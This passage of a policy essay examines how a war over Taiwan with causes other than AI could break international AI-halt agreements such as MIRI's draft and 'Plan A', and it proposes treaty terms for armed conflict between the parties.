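MIRI also considered three ways to discourage withdrawal: kill switches that each side could use on the other's chips, hardware that needs several countries' permission to keep running, and data centres in third countries. It left all three out of the draft. Omitting them avoids giving either side a new weapon in a war over another issue, but it leaves both able to restart large training runs fairly quickly. MIRI acknowledges this objection and says that destroying existing chips and factories would give other countries far longer to react, perhaps a decade or more.

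If an outside war broke the agreement, MIRI's version would probably leave a less dangerous world than Plan A's. It restricts the research that makes AI more capable, and it lets the council limit chip production so that no country builds up a large reserve. Plan A would leave behind more compute, and its models would be closer to an intelligence explosion. But MIRI's halt might last for decades, so there would be many more years in which a war could break it.

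One of MIRI's recommendations for the present also increases exposure to a Taiwan crisis. MIRI wants advanced chipmaking to stay in a small group of countries because a concentrated industry is easier to monitor. That group could include several countries with spare capacity, but unless they could replace some of Taiwan's current production, one war could still stop most advanced chipmaking.

### Do AI forecasts assume that any Taiwan war will be about AI?

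According to the forum essay, most AI forecasts treat a Taiwan conflict as largely about AI. The two main examples are *AI 2027* and an unnamed scenario that the essay links to, in which China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. Plan B is a third example.

Three stories are a small sample, and two of them come from the same research group. *Situational Awareness* points the other way, because it takes the possibility of an invasion from people who study Taiwan and considers it alongside the AI race. Other works include no Taiwan war, which doesn't amount to an assumption about what would cause one. CFG, a European think tank, has published five scenarios arranged by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is. In one, rising geopolitical tensions help dry up investment in large AI projects, which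 is an outside influence on AI but a much milder one than a blockade.

The claim is more accurate if it covers only scenarios that include a Taiwan conflict. In these, AI usually causes the conflict, probably because the scenarios are about AI and a war with another cause would look like a digression. Wars with other causes appear more often in forum posts. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan joining those in Ukraine and Iran, while economic warfare ends the American AI boom and China takes the lead by about 2030. A reader replied that a collapse in trade would hurt AI in both countries. Neither the post nor the reply offers a detailed model, but they raise the question of how a war that AI didn't cause would affect AI development, which the longer scenarios mostly don't address.

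### Can a plan leave out shocks like this one?

Nobody can write a plan that covers every pandemic, financial crash and assassination. A scenario that includes a war may also get its date, cause and result wrong, and readers may then remember the war and forget the argument about AI. Even *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a forecasting model can leave out outside shocks, as long as forecasters say so clearly and estimate the chance of a shock when it is significant.

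This is a sound defence of *AI 2027*, but it becomes weaker as a plan gets longer. Suppose an agreement improves relations enough to cut the risk of an invasion to 2% a year. The chance of at least one invasion is then about 18% over 10 years and 33% over 20. At the 4.5% a year implied by the older forecast, it is 37% over 10 years and 60% over 20. Nobody can forecast wars that far ahead with any confidence, and these figures leave out blockades. Still, an 18% risk is high enough to justify checking whether a plan could withstand an invasion.

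The number of safeguards a crisis could affect matters as much as its likelihood. Few events other than a Taiwan or great-power crisis could strain all five within a few months. A major earthquake in Taiwan could also stop the chip factories, but it would give Washington and Beijing no reason to end their talks and might give them a reason to cooperate. A recession would cut spending on data centres, but it would not make evaluators need security clearances.

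A proposal could cover a Taiwan war through a general rule for armed conflict between the parties, which wouldn't require predicting that war or asking Beijing to sign a document that names Taiwan. In MIRI's agreement, the rule could keep the limits on training in force while inspections were suspended, and let a neutral country's inspectors check that idle chips stayed off. In Plan A, it could state whether a war over something other than AI allows either side to use its kill switches, and what happens to data centres that one side captures. Governments might ignore such terms in a long war, but they might keep to them in a quarantine or a short blockade, when both sides were still looking for reasons not to escalate.
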